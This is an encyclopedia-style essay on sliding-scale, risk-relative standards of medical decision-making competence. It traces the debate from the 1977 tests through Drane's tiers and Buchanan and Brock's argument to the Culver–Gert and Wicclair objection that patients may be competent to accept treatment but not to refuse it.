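# Risk-relative standards of competence and the asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment

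## What it means to be competent to decide

Competence, in medicine and medical law, means having enough ability to make a particular decision that others must honour one's choice. Doctors, judges and relatives use the idea when they doubt a patient's judgement, for example when a man with dementia refuses an operation or a woman with delusions agrees to join a drug trial. Some consider only the person's abilities, such as understanding the facts and reasoning about them. Many also consider how dangerous the choice is, and expect more of someone taking a serious risk. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, describe this practice as widely accepted among clinicians. A risk-relative standard, or sliding scale, is any rule that requires more for a finding of competence as the risk rises. A fixed standard requires the same level of ability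 however much is at stake. Philosophers, lawyers and clinicians have argued over sliding scales since the late 1970s.

Many authors, and English law, use "capacity" instead of "competence". A common rule of thumb reserves "capacity" for a clinician's finding and "competence" for a court's. Hawkins and Charland explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* that this rule fails because a clinician's finding usually has legal force until somebody challenges it in court, and because the legal term is "capacity" in Britain and "competence" in the United States. For medical decisions, the two words mean the same thing.

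The idea of competence developed alongside informed consent, a doctrine from the second half of the twentieth century. It requires doctors and researchers to get a person's informed and voluntary agreement before treating or studying them. A fair way to tell which patients could decide for themselves became necessary only once patients, rather than doctors, began making the decisions.

### What a finding of competence does

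A competent patient has decisional authority, which is the right to have her choice settle what happens, even when she chooses badly. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, and a patient worn out by years of dialysis may stop it and die. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they decide unwisely. Hawkins and Charland recall that doctors used to assume a patient lacked capacity merely because she had rejected treatment they thought good for her.

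If the patient is incompetent, the decision passes to a surrogate, usually a relative, who may authorise treatment the patient refuses. Under the Act, anyone who acts or decides for a person without capacity must do so in that person's best interests. The patient's wishes still matter because how well her life goes depends partly on what she cares about, forced treatment may fail if she will not cooperate, and a patient with a chronic mental illness may lose trust in doctors she will probably need again. A surrogate may therefore have good reason to respect a refusal that he or she has the authority to override.

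*Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) defines a patient as having decisional authority over a choice when her decision will in fact determine which option prevails. Whether she ought to have that authority is a separate question. Medical ethicists usually answer that she ought to have it if and only if she is competent, which is why they often call competence a gate-keeper.

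### One decision at one time

Assessors judge whether a person is competent to make a particular decision at a particular time. *Making decisions*, a British government guide for health and care staff, gives the example of a person with a learning disability who may be unable to decide where to live but able to decide what to eat and wear. Someone too depressed to make a decision this month may be able to make it when the depression lifts.

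Fogal and Schwan give two reasons why a patient's competence can vary. Decisions differ in content, so a patient may be able to reason about when to leave hospital but not about the goals of her care. Her circumstances also change, including how well she has slept, how long she has to think, and what is distracting her. A drug may leave her confused for some hours and clear-headed before the next dose, and a person with moderate dementia may struggle to follow a discussion among strangers. Good practice is to assess people when and where they are at their best. Almost everyone accepts that content and circumstances matter. The dispute over sliding scales is about whether risk should matter too.

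Many Western legal systems also presume that adults are competent. Under the Mental Capacity Act, everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it, so the burden of proof is on whoever doubts it. In its *Guidance to support implementation of the Mental Capacity Act in acute trusts*, NHS England asks hospital staff to assess capacity whenever they have reason to doubt that someone can make a specific decision at a specific time.

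Such doubts are often justified. A meta-analysis by Sessums and colleagues, which Fogal and Schwan cite, found that 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of patients on medical wards and 44% of nursing-home residents lacked the capacity to make a treatment decision. A hospital that presumed competence without ever checking would act on the choices of the roughly one in four medical inpatients who are not competent to make them.

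### A yes-or-no verdict on abilities that come in degrees

Assessors usually look for four decision-making abilities: to understand the relevant facts, to appreciate that they apply to oneself, to reason about the options, and to communicate a choice. English law words the list a little differently, as the ability to understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information and to communicate a decision. Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) note in *Broad concepts and messy realities* that a growing number of countries do the same.

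People have these abilities to different degrees, but the verdict on competence must be yes or no, because someone must have the final say and no one can partly have it. So there has to be a threshold, a level of ability at which a person counts as competent. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, points out that talk of a threshold already implies a scale. We can set a threshold for being tall because height comes in degrees, but not for having two legs.

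Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, place decision-making abilities on a scale from 0 (a coma) to 100 (perfect abilities). Cases near the ends are obvious, and the threshold falls in a zone of uncertainty between them. Kim and Berens put a fixed threshold at the midpoint, while a sliding-scale standard lowers it when little is at stake and raises it when much is. As long as the threshold stays inside the zone, people near the ends get the same result under either standard, and the dispute concerns only those in the middle.

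Wherever the threshold for competence is set, assessors will make two kinds of mistake. They may judge an incompetent person competent and wrongly honour her choice, or judge a competent person incompetent and wrongly override hers. Raising the threshold makes wrongly honoured choices rarer and wrongly overridden ones more common, and lowering it does the reverse.

The threshold for competence also has an upper limit. Hawkins and Charland report general agreement that any acceptable account must count most ordinary adults as competent most of the time. They note that some theorists want patients to grasp what it would feel like to live with each possible outcome. Psychologists have found that most people are poor at predicting their own future feelings, so a strict version of this requirement would disqualify a large part of the healthy population.

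### Soft and hard paternalism

To act paternalistically is to interfere with someone for her own good and without her consent. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not autonomous, meaning not the person's own in the sense that deserves respect. Hard paternalism sometimes interferes with autonomous choices too. The standard example for distinguishing them is John Stuart Mill's damaged bridge. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, a man is about to cross, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to hold him back even then.

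Most medical ethics allows only soft paternalism, and the rules about competence follow from that. Jonathan Pugh explains in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (2024) that if a patient has the abilities she needs to choose autonomously, respect for her choice comes before concern for her welfare. If she lacks them, her refusal carries no weight as an autonomous choice, and nothing counts against helping her.

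One reason to put autonomy first is that people are the best judges of their own interests. Pugh, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, accepts this reason but thinks it is not enough. If we think a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for him should be left to smoke, we cannot be relying on his choice as evidence of what is good for him. Dworkin argues instead that autonomy matters because it lets people shape a life around their own values. Kantians argue that overruling a rational adult for her own good uses her as a means to that good. These arguments persuade most medical ethicists, but Fogal and Schwan think that overriding an autonomous choice is sometimes justified, and that doctors who do it should say so openly.

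The relation between competence and autonomy is also disputed. Pugh takes competence to be having the abilities that an autonomous choice requires. Hawkins and Charland are more doubtful. They argue that clinicians and lawyers developed the working notion of competence largely without help from philosophical theories of autonomy, which are too abstract to guide an assessment and so demanding that they would count far too many ordinary decisions as non-autonomous. It therefore remains an open question whether competence and autonomy coincide. If they do not, a doctor who overrules a patient judged incompetent may be overriding an autonomous choice, and so practising hard paternalism while believing it to be soft.

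### Joe's operation

Pugh illustrates the trouble with sliding scales through a patient called Joe. Doctors have found Joe's cancer early, in a place that is easy to reach, and offer him a simple, safe operation that may save his life. Under a sliding scale, Joe could be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

This asymmetry arises only when the standard of competence depends on the risk of the option the patient picks, rather than the risk of the decision as a whole. Fogal and Schwan compare two patients. One is choosing between a slightly weaker painkiller with no side effects and a slightly stronger one that may cause nausea. The other must choose between a treatment that will prolong her life with much suffering and a more comfortable course that will shorten it. If the standard depends on the decision as a whole, it is higher for the second patient, but it is the same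 whichever option she picks. Joe's options differ greatly in risk, since accepting is safe and refusing may kill him.

Risk is also different from difficulty. Joe's decision is easy to understand, since it involves one operation, a small danger and a large benefit. If he must show more ability to refuse than to accept, the reason cannot be that refusing is harder to understand. Everybody agrees that a harder decision calls for more ability, but only defenders of sliding scales hold that greater risk alone raises the standard.

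Versions of the sliding scale differ in what they require more of as risk increases. In the rising-ability version, the level of decision-making ability needed for competence rises with the risk of the choice. In Fogal and Schwan's example, a patient choosing a painkiller needs only modest abilities, while a patient deciding about life-prolonging treatment needs robust ones.

In the rising-evidence version, the threshold for competence stays the same, but riskier choices require stronger evidence that the person meets it. Suppose that after a short talk, the doctor thinks Joe has probably understood but is far from certain. That may be enough for Joe to accept treatment but not to refuse it. In *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021), Graber bases a standard of this kind partly on the presumption of competence.

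The rising-scrutiny version requires more time, expertise and effort in the assessment. Lawlor takes an example from the philosopher Ian Wilks, an early defender of sliding scales. A nurse offers treatment to a 76-year-old man in hospital. If he accepts, nobody makes any special effort to check his competence. If he refuses, the staff are likely to put great effort into testing it.

Evidence and scrutiny are easily confused because more scrutiny usually brings in more evidence, but a rule can require thorough scrutiny without requiring strong evidence. Suppose a psychiatrist assesses Joe for a whole afternoon, as thoroughly as anyone could ask, and still thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that he is competent. Joe fails if the rule requires strong evidence of competence before she may honour a refusal, but passes if it requires only a thorough assessment and then the likelier verdict.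 Requiring strong evidence of competence pushes doubtful cases towards "incompetent", whereas more scrutiny may as easily show that a patient is competent as that he is not.

Authors often don't keep the three ideas separate. Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications and found 22 that supported raising the threshold, 12 that supported raising only the required evidence or confidence, and 7 that supported neither. Some of the 22 supported both, and terminology varied between authors. The review had no separate category for scrutiny. Pugh defends what he calls a "quality of evidence" view, but he explains better evidence mainly as the product of more thorough assessment.

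The slippage between versions matters because an objection to one may not apply to another. The critics in Berens and Kim's review attacked only the rising threshold, not the demand for more evidence. Someone who finds it absurd that Joe should need more understanding to refuse treatment than to accept it can still want his doctor to sit with him for another hour before letting him go home.

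## The first sliding scales, 1977 to 1989

Sliding scales began as a description of what American doctors were already doing. Informed consent had made competence important, but there was no agreed test for it. *Tests of Competency to Consent to Treatment* (Roth, Meisel and Lidz, 1977) described five tests then in use. They required, respectively, that the patient express a choice, that the choice be reasonable, that it be based on rational reasons, that the patient be able to understand the information, and that she actually understand it.

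These tests can give opposite results for the same patient. Joe, who refuses a safe operation that may save his life, passes if he only has to express a choice and fails if he has to make a reasonable one. If the test is understanding, someone has to talk to him to find out whether he passes.

Roth and colleagues found that the tests assessors stress depend mainly on whether the treatment promises more good than harm and whether the patient accepts it. Assessors set a low standard for a patient who accepts a promising treatment and a high one for a patient who refuses it. When the treatment seems likely to do more harm than good, they do the opposite. In effect, they choose the test most likely to produce the outcome they think best.

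Roth and colleagues argued from clinical cases in psychiatry and did not count how often this happens. The pattern could mean that doctors were bending the idea of competence to get their way, or that they were following a sensible policy nobody had yet written down. Most writers who took up the subject over the next decade read it as a policy and tried to justify it.

### The President's Commission

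*Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, gave the first of these justifications to carry official weight. The US Congress had asked the Commission, a panel mostly of doctors and academics, to study informed consent. Alan Meisel, who had worked on the 1977 paper, was an assistant director of its staff. The staff also included two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who later gave the sliding scale its best-known defence.

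According to the Commission, informed consent promotes two values, the patient's well-being and her self-determination. Letting patients decide usually serves both. But some patients cannot make decisions that advance their own interests, and following their instructions may injure them and defeat their long-term aims. The Commission believed that most people would want protection if they lost the ability to decide, but it admitted that protecting a patient means disregarding what she now says she wants. It concluded that every finding about capacity balances the two values. Some commentators thought that the meaning of capacity did not depend on circumstances. The Commission accepted this for infants and comatose patients but found it inadequate for doubtful cases.

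In one of the Commission's examples, a man in the prime of life has a heart attack during a poker game. He refuses to go to hospital because he is winning and wants to play out his hand. Letting him stay respects his authority to decide for himself but frustrates his apparent wish for a long and full life. The Commission thought that the usual reason for overriding such a choice is the patient's well-being.

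The Commission drew on the idea of a balance for its rule that assessors should consider the possible consequences of the patient's decision. When these are serious, assessors should be more certain that the patient has the necessary level of capacity. When little is at stake, they may lower the required level and look less closely at whether the patient meets it. This passage contains all three versions of the sliding scale. Requiring more certainty is the rising-evidence version, changing the required level is the rising-ability version, and looking more or less closely is the rising-scrutiny version. The Commission did not separate them, and it asked for more certainty when the consequences are serious but changed the required ability only when little is at stake. A reader could therefore take the passage to support a threshold that never rises above the normal level, with stronger proof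 required for grave decisions.

The Commission gave the example of a patient who can decide about a fairly unimportant drug but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb. Because the example compares two separate decisions, it leaves open whether the same patient could be competent to accept the amputation but incompetent to refuse it. Elsewhere, the Commission wrote that capacity does not depend on the decision the patient reaches, which seems to rule out this asymmetry.

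It also rejected two of the tests that Roth and colleagues had described. Expressing a choice is not enough when the patient's well-being is at risk, because a person can express a choice that rests on a serious mistake. Judging patients by whether their choices are correct would let a doctor declare anyone who disagreed with him incompetent.

The Commission nevertheless treated refusals differently from acceptances. It observed that doctors seldom question the capacity of a coherent adult who accepts their advice, and it found this practice generally satisfactory. If doctors found such a patient incapable, her surrogate would usually follow the same advice, so she would lose her say and almost always get the same treatment. The Commission conceded that thoroughly assessing every patient who faces a significant decision would improve some decisions, but it thought this would cost too much.

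A refusal, by contrast, may justify a careful evaluation, although the doctor must start by presuming that the patient has capacity. If the patient understands her situation and reasons soundly, the doctor should accept her choice. This asymmetry affects who gets assessed, but it does not require anyone to show more ability in order to refuse.

Many refusals also stem from poor communication rather than incapacity. Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth studied treatment refusals in hospitals for the Commission and found that staff often failed to tell patients what they had ordered for them or why. Some patients turned down routine tests and drugs until someone explained them.

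### Drane's three tiers

James Drane, an American ethicist, turned the Commission's flexible approach into a definite scheme, which he published in *JAMA* in 1984 and in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1985. Many credit him with originating the sliding scale, although Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, points out that others had made similar suggestions before him.

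Drane's scheme has three tiers. The table below follows *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), in which Culver and Gert summarize his 1985 article and reject the scheme. The clinical examples are adapted from Schöne-Seifert's discussion and are not Drane's own.

| Tier | Kind of decision | Ability required | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Accepting a treatment with high benefit, low risk and few alternatives | Being aware of one's medical situation and saying yes, with no test of understanding | A severely demented patient accepts antibiotics for a urinary infection |
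| Two | Deciding when the diagnosis is doubtful, when the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or when there are alternatives, including no treatment | Understanding the risks and outcomes of the options, and deciding on that basis | A patient decides about complex brain surgery with uncertain benefits |
| Three | Making a choice that is life-threatening and that doctors and the public would consider irrational | Giving reasons that show one has thought through the medical issues and related them to one's values | The demented patient refuses the antibiotics |

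A patient who nods when a nurse offers a tablet meets the standard of Drane's bottom tier, even if she has no idea what the tablet is for. The Commission had rejected a similar test, based on expressed choice, but only for decisions that might compromise the patient's well-being. Drane confined his to safe and useful treatments.

This restriction protects the patient from harm, but it does not turn her nod into informed consent. The treatment is justified because it is good for her, and it would be just as good for her if she were incompetent and a relative had agreed to it. Calling her competent saves the staff from having to find that relative, but it adds little to her control over her own life, particularly as she may lose the authority to decide as soon as she refuses.

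For the top tier, Drane allowed that a patient's reasons for a dangerous choice need not be scientific or publicly accepted, but he said that they could not be "purely private or idiosyncratic". A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood would presumably pass because many other people share the belief, while someone with an equally sincere belief that nobody shares might fail, however clearly he explained it. The Commission had said only that very idiosyncratic goals may raise questions about a person's capacity.

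Culver and Gert add that the scale changes what it measures, from how much the patient understands in the lower tiers to how rational her decision is at the top. A patient can understand her illness as well as her doctors do and still fail tier three because she will not give the right kind of reasons.

Drane's scheme ties the standard of competence to the option the patient chooses. When a patient is offered safe and effective treatment, accepting it falls in tier one, but refusing it falls in tier three if she may die as a result. Agreeing to a dangerous and pointless treatment also falls in tier three.

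Schöne-Seifert finds two arguments for the scheme in Drane's article, neither developed at length. One is that doctors must balance respect for autonomy against the patient's benefit. The other is that the scheme fits common clinical practice, which, as she says, will not persuade anyone who thinks the practice is wrong. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had already supported a fixed threshold instead in the first edition of their textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979).

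### Buchanan and Brock's argument

Buchanan and Brock supplied the fuller argument that Drane's scheme lacked, first in a long article in the *Milbank Quarterly* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) and then in a book, *Deciding for Others* (1989). The article appeared in a special issue on decisions for demented and dying patients, which grew out of work for the Office of Technology Assessment, a body that advised Congress (Wikler, 1986). Buchanan and Brock's main subject was how surrogates should decide, and they needed an account of competence to say which patients needed a surrogate.

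They began with the purpose of a finding of competence, which is to separate patients who decide for themselves from those who need a surrogate. They therefore treated competence as reaching a threshold for a particular decision. Proponents of the fixed standards they opposed did the same, but the two sides disagreed about how to set the threshold.

Buchanan and Brock held that sorting patients into competent and incompetent serves the same two values the Commission had named, respecting the patient's self-determination and protecting her well-being. A lower threshold favours self-determination and a higher one favours well-being, and facts about the human mind do not determine where to set it. Buchanan and Brock said that no single weighting of the two values is uniquely correct, and that people weigh them differently.

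Buchanan and Brock argued that the right balance between self-determination and well-being changes with the harm a choice is likely to cause. If a patient with poor understanding chooses the less effective of two mild painkillers, honouring her choice does almost no damage to her well-being, so her self-determination easily outweighs it. If she chooses something that will probably kill her, her well-being counts for much more. They concluded that no single standard of competence can be adequate for all decisions, because a threshold that strikes the right balance in the first case will not do so in the second.

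An assessor compares the expected benefits and risks of the patient's choice with those of the alternatives. The patient needs only a minimal level of competence if the choice is substantially better than the alternatives, an intermediate level if it is about as good, and the maximal level if it is substantially worse.

One way to make sense of a standard that depends on other people's opinion of the choice is to ask what reason we have to think the choice is good for the patient. When she accepts what her doctors recommend, their judgement is a reason, even if hers is poor. When she refuses it, the only reason is that she, who knows her own values, has judged the alternative better, so the case for following her choice depends much more on how good her judgement is.

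Buchanan and Brock also insisted that an adequate standard looks mainly at the patient's understanding and reasoning, not at her decision. Their view is consistent with this if her choice only sets how much ability she needs, and the assessor then examines her thinking to see whether she has it. She could still refuse a life-saving treatment by showing that she understands and reasons well enough. But her choice still affects the verdict, because it determines which test she has to pass.

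They acknowledged that this led to the asymmetry. If a patient is competent to consent to a treatment, they wrote, "it does not follow that the patient is competent to refuse it". In their example, an otherwise healthy person who needs a low-risk procedure to save his life should need only a minimal level of competence to consent to it, but the highest level to refuse it.

### Joe's case in numbers

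Joe's situation is the one Buchanan and Brock described, and invented figures can illustrate how their rule applies to him. Suppose an assessor can measure Joe's decision-making abilities exactly and puts them at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Accepting the operation carries a 1% risk of death and refusing it a 60% risk, so the assessor sets the threshold at 30 for accepting and 70 for refusing.

| Joe's choice | Risk of death | Threshold | Joe's ability | Verdict |
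|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the operation | 1% | 30 | 50 | Competent |
| Refuse the operation | 60% | 70 | 50 | Not competent |

No fixed standard can produce this result. If the threshold is 50 or lower, Joe is competent both to accept and to refuse. If it is higher than 50, he is competent to do neither, and a surrogate decides.

The same thing happens to everyone whose ability is at least 30 but below 70. People below 30 are not competent to make either choice, and people at 70 or above are competent to make both. Moving the thresholds closer together, to 45 and 55 for example, would put fewer people in Joe's position, but any gap would leave some there. If the operation carried a 60% risk of death and leaving the cancer alone carried a 1% risk, the thresholds would switch, and Joe would be competent to refuse the operation but not to accept it.

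In practice, Joe's answer may make no difference. If he says yes, the surgeon operates, and if he says no, the decision passes to a surrogate, who will probably agree to a safe operation that may save his life. Only a surrogate who gave Joe's refusal great weight would uphold it.

A risk-relative standard could avoid the asymmetry by setting a single threshold for Joe's whole decision. At 70, Joe could not accept a safe operation without a surrogate's help, although he understands it reasonably well and his doctors recommend it. At 30, he could refuse and take a 60% risk of death with abilities that Buchanan and Brock would think too weak for such a choice. Any threshold between them would have one of these two results. Setting a separate threshold for each option avoids both, and this is the best reason for accepting the asymmetry. It will not persuade someone who thinks that a person with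 Joe's abilities should be free to refuse.

### Why they accepted it

In an unpublished draft, Culver and Gert had suggested to Buchanan and Brock another way to protect patients like Joe. Under their proposal, competence would mean only that the patient understands the relevant information and appreciates how it applies to her. Doctors could then openly overrule a competent patient in the rare case where her refusal was seriously irrational. This would give patients much the same protection without calling anyone competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it.

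Buchanan and Brock answered the draft in their 1989 book. They conceded that competence, in ordinary usage, belongs to a person and not to a decision, and that it means reaching a minimum level. Had they been designing a system from scratch, they would have counted this in favour of Culver and Gert's definition. But they were analysing an existing legal and medical practice, in which doctors must respect the informed and voluntary choices of competent patients. Giving up that principle would mean a basic change in the law. They also feared that doctors would abuse a power to overrule irrational choices, because people already call patients' choices irrational when they do not share the unusual values behind them.

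The fear was reasonable, but it also applies to Buchanan and Brock's own rule. Their assessor has to judge whether the patient's choice is substantially worse than the alternatives, and is more likely to judge it so when the patient has unusual values. She then faces the highest threshold. She can still be found competent if she shows enough understanding and reasoning, whatever the assessor thinks of her values, but how much this protects her depends on how high the threshold goes.

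### Feinberg's version

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defended a similar rule in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on the moral limits of the criminal law. Feinberg was a soft paternalist, and he wrote about dangerous conduct in general, not only medical treatment. Under his rule, the riskier the conduct and the harder the harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be before others have to leave the person alone.

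Feinberg did not think a choice's foolishness alone justified interfering with it. Schöne-Seifert notes that Feinberg distinguished the rationality of a decision, which concerns how the person reached it, from its reasonableness. A patient who refuses Joe's operation for reasons everyone else thinks are bad may be unreasonable and still choose voluntarily.

Buchanan and Brock could explain directly why the threshold for competence should rise with risk, because they counted well-being among the values that a standard of competence should protect. A soft paternalist cannot give this explanation, since he may not weigh a person's welfare against a choice that is truly the person's own. He can say that it is worse to misjudge how voluntary a choice is when the choice may be fatal, but that is a reason to be surer of the judgement and does not obviously show that the choice itself must be more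 voluntary.

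## The asymmetry objection and the first replies, 1990 to 1991

Buchanan and Brock knew that their rule made some patients competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, and they kept the rule anyway. Culver and Gert, a psychiatrist and a philosopher at Dartmouth, argued in 1990 that this result was a reason to reject the rule. The philosopher Mark Wicclair raised the same problem in *Patient decision-making capacity and risk* (1991). Brock and the Australian legal scholar Loane Skene both answered him in the same issue of *Bioethics*, Skene in *Risk-related standard inevitable in assessing competence* (1991). Berens and Kim found that writers on sliding scales discuss the asymmetry argument more than any other.

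### The argument in steps

Culver and Gert put the objection a little differently from Wicclair, but its core is the same:

1. Choosing between accepting and refusing a treatment requires understanding and weighing both options.
2. Accepting the treatment and refusing it therefore require the same decision-making abilities.
3. Being competent to make a choice means having the abilities that the choice requires.
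4. A person is therefore competent both to accept and to refuse, or competent to do neither.
5. Under Buchanan and Brock's rule, a person can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.
6. Buchanan and Brock's rule is therefore mistaken.

Buchanan and Brock themselves acknowledged that the rule has this result, so nobody disputes it. Their defenders can reply either that accepting and refusing treatment require different abilities, or that they require the same abilities to different degrees.

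### When two decisions are of the same kind

Culver and Gert accept that a person can be competent to make some decisions and not others. For example, someone may be competent to make a decision whose consequences are all immediate but not one whose consequences lie years ahead. So they need a way to tell when two decisions are of the same kind. They treat two decisions as the same kind if a person who understands and appreciates the information relevant to deciding one way also understands and appreciates the information relevant to deciding the other way.

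To accept or refuse his operation, Joe has to understand that he has cancer, that the operation is safe, and that he may die without it. Choices that depend on the same facts are the same kind of decision regardless of risk, even if one is harmless and the other fatal. So if Joe is competent to make one of these choices, he is competent to make the other.

Culver and Gert define competence by understanding and appreciation. A patient who has shown both may decide by tossing a coin and still be competent. Ideally, an assessor should judge competence before the patient decides, so that her answer cannot affect the verdict.

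The claim that choosing requires understanding both options is hard to deny. Schöne-Seifert points out that a choice about treatment is a comparison, since a patient who goes without a treatment gives up the chance of benefiting from it. She tests this against an apparent counterexample. Soon after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, a politician who knows nothing about nuclear power turns down the job of running nuclear policy. The politician is surely competent to decline the job, but it sounds odd to call her competent to accept it. Schöne-Seifert answers that deciding whether to take the job is different from making the decisions that come with it. To answer the offer, the politician needs a rough idea of what the job demands and what would follow from saying yes or no. If she has that, she is competent to give either answer, even if she would do the job badly.

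Mellgard and Gligorov, in *Complexity, not Severity*, challenge the claim with the example of dialysis. They argue that a patient has to understand that she will die and what dying would be like in order to refuse it, and what the treatment involves and what her life on it would be like in order to accept it. But a patient who agreed to dialysis without knowing that she would die without it would not understand why anyone was offering it. She may need more detail about the option she is leaning towards, but she needs the main facts about both.

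Their point about values is better. Suppose a patient has always wanted doctors to prolong her life. She can accept dialysis by applying that value, but to refuse it she has to revise the value, which may take mental resources that dementia has weakened. She might then be able to accept but not to refuse. This is an exception to Culver and Gert's rule, which is based only on information, but it arises from her history, not from the danger of refusing. Mellgard and Gligorov agree that if the two choices draw on the same facts and values, a patient who can accept can also refuse.

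They also misread Culver and Gert as treating competence as a general ability. Culver and Gert offer a rule for sorting decisions into kinds because they think a person may be competent to make one kind and not another.

### Brock's reply that the reasoning differs

Brock argued that accepting and refusing treatment rest on different reasoning. Suppose Joe accepts the operation because he wants to live and thinks his surgeon knows her job. Now suppose he refuses it because he thinks the tumour will go away if he eats well. An assessor who examines his reasoning will find it sound in the first case and badly mistaken in the second. She can reasonably accept his consent and doubt his refusal, although both answer the same question.

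This example shows that the asymmetry is not absurd in itself, but it does not support a sliding scale. Joe's two answers get different verdicts because one of them rests on a mistake. A fixed standard for reasoning would give the same verdicts, even if the tumour were harmless. Buchanan and Brock's rule also separates the two answers when Joe reasons equally well on both sides, so a difference in reasoning cannot explain the asymmetry there. If he scores 50 whichever way he decides, he still falls short of the 70 he needs to refuse.

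Culver and Gert can also reply that how a person reasons on one occasion is not the same as his ability to reason. If Joe could have followed the argument for the operation, he has the ability, and his refusal shows only that he did not use it. His doctors can still correct his false belief about his diet without first deciding that he is incompetent, because, as Schöne-Seifert explains, valid consent usually requires actually understanding the choice as well as being competent to make it.

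### How much ability is enough

The objection is weaker when it moves from "the same abilities" to "competent to do both or neither". Two choices can require the same abilities in different amounts, and Buchanan and Brock's claim is about the amount. If the objection assumes that one amount must be enough for both choices, it assumes what they deny. Its supporters need a separate reason for thinking that the amount cannot vary.

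The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her ability is the same whether failing would lose her a nice breakfast or a place at chef school, but whether nine out of ten is good enough may well depend on what she stands to lose. Hawkins and Charland concede to the critics that requiring more ability when more is at stake seems to be about protection rather than ability.

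Elyn Saks, a law professor at the University of Southern California, uses a similar example to explain the sliding scale in *Competency to Refuse Treatment* (1991). We say that an ordinary person speaks Spanish if she can usually make herself understood. We expect an interpreter to be fluent, even if she is translating the same sentences, because her mistakes may do serious harm. But Saks thinks that "competency" does not work this way, and she compares it with "negligence". The law may have reasons to demand an unusually high standard of care in some settings, but we do not call a person negligent for falling short of that standard. When the law requires less care than usual, it uses a different term, "grossly negligent". By the same logic, anyone who requires an unusual level of ability should use another word for it.

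Ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the matter, because Buchanan and Brock had already admitted that they use "competence" differently. Culver and Gert have better arguments in three of their cases.

In one case, a severely depressed man in a psychiatric unit refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) because he wants to die. He knows that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible and that ECT would work. As he becomes dangerously dehydrated, the staff prepare a drip. His mood lifts slightly, and he agrees to the drip and to ECT. Nobody questions his competence. Then, just before the needle goes in, his mood drops and he refuses again. Culver and Gert think his doctors should treat him. But they say the doctors cannot honestly justify this by calling him incompetent, because he has learned nothing new and his intellect has not changed. They ask what he could do to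 prove his competence while still refusing.

Buchanan and Brock can answer that the man could meet their highest standard. But he already seems to understand his situation quite well. If that understanding meets the standard, their rule allows him to starve. If it doesn't, they have to say what he is missing, and pointing to his choice would not answer that.

The second case is aimed at Drane's scheme. A depressed doctor refuses treatment for a disabling illness. He understands it as well as his own doctors do, so he is competent under the middle tier. Then the illness becomes life-threatening and he refuses again, with the same beliefs, motives and understanding as before. He now has to give reasons that are not merely private, or he is incompetent.

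In the third case, two expert doctors examine a man with puzzling symptoms. They agree completely about his state of mind, but only one thinks he is in danger. When he refuses further tests, that doctor finds him incompetent and the other finds him competent.

### Brock's reply that competence settles who decides

These results are strange only if competence is a fact about the patient alone, and Brock denied that it was. He argued that a finding of competence also settles who decides. If the two doctors are asking who should decide, their disagreement is unsurprising, because they disagree about how much their patient has to lose. Critics disputed this understanding of competence and accused defenders of sliding scales of confusing a patient's abilities with the right to decide.

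Brock's reply answers the charge of incoherence, because a person can have the authority to make one choice and not another. A shop assistant, for example, may be free to sell a lamp at the marked price but have to call the manager before selling it for less. In *The Debate over Risk‐related Standards of Competence* (1997), Ian Wilks defended the asymmetry with the example of an acrobat who is competent to walk a high wire only with a net below.

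Culver and Gert draw on Buchanan and Brock's own statement that the main purpose of assessing competence is to determine whether the patient keeps the right to accept or refuse a procedure. Joe, with an ability of 50, does not keep that right, because he has the authority only to accept. If his doctors will act only on a yes, it is misleading to say that he is deciding.

Culver and Gert go further and claim that, under the rule, no patient in Joe's situation could ever count as competent before choosing, because refusing would always make him incompetent. They exaggerate, since a patient who meets the higher threshold can refuse and still count as competent, but the claim is true of everyone between the two thresholds. Brock can say without contradiction that these patients are competent to accept treatment. However, they lack the freedom to choose either way, which a finding of competence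 is supposed to give them.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Wicclair also objected that assessors are supposed to judge how a patient reaches her decision, but if the standard depends on how risky her choice is, they are partly judging the outcome. This doesn't affect a patient who meets the highest standard, because she counts as competent whatever she chooses. But Joe reasons equally well whether he accepts or refuses, and the verdict on his competence still depends on his choice. The rule gives different verdicts for accepting and refusing only for patients like him, who meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

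Judging only the process also has a problem, which Culver and Gert illustrate with another depressed patient. He knows that drugs have failed, that ECT has at least a 60 to 70 per cent chance of curing him, and that without it he has a 20 to 30 per cent risk of dying. He wants to live, but he dreads ECT so much that he cannot sign the form, and he calls his fear stupid. He understands his situation, so on most accounts he is competent, and his doctors may have to let him die.

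In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawkins and Charland discuss a similar patient and conclude that a pure process standard would have to respect her refusal, because refusing is consistent with what she currently cares about most, which is avoiding ECT. They still think most clinicians are right to look only at process, because any standard based even partly on outcomes threatens people with unusual values.

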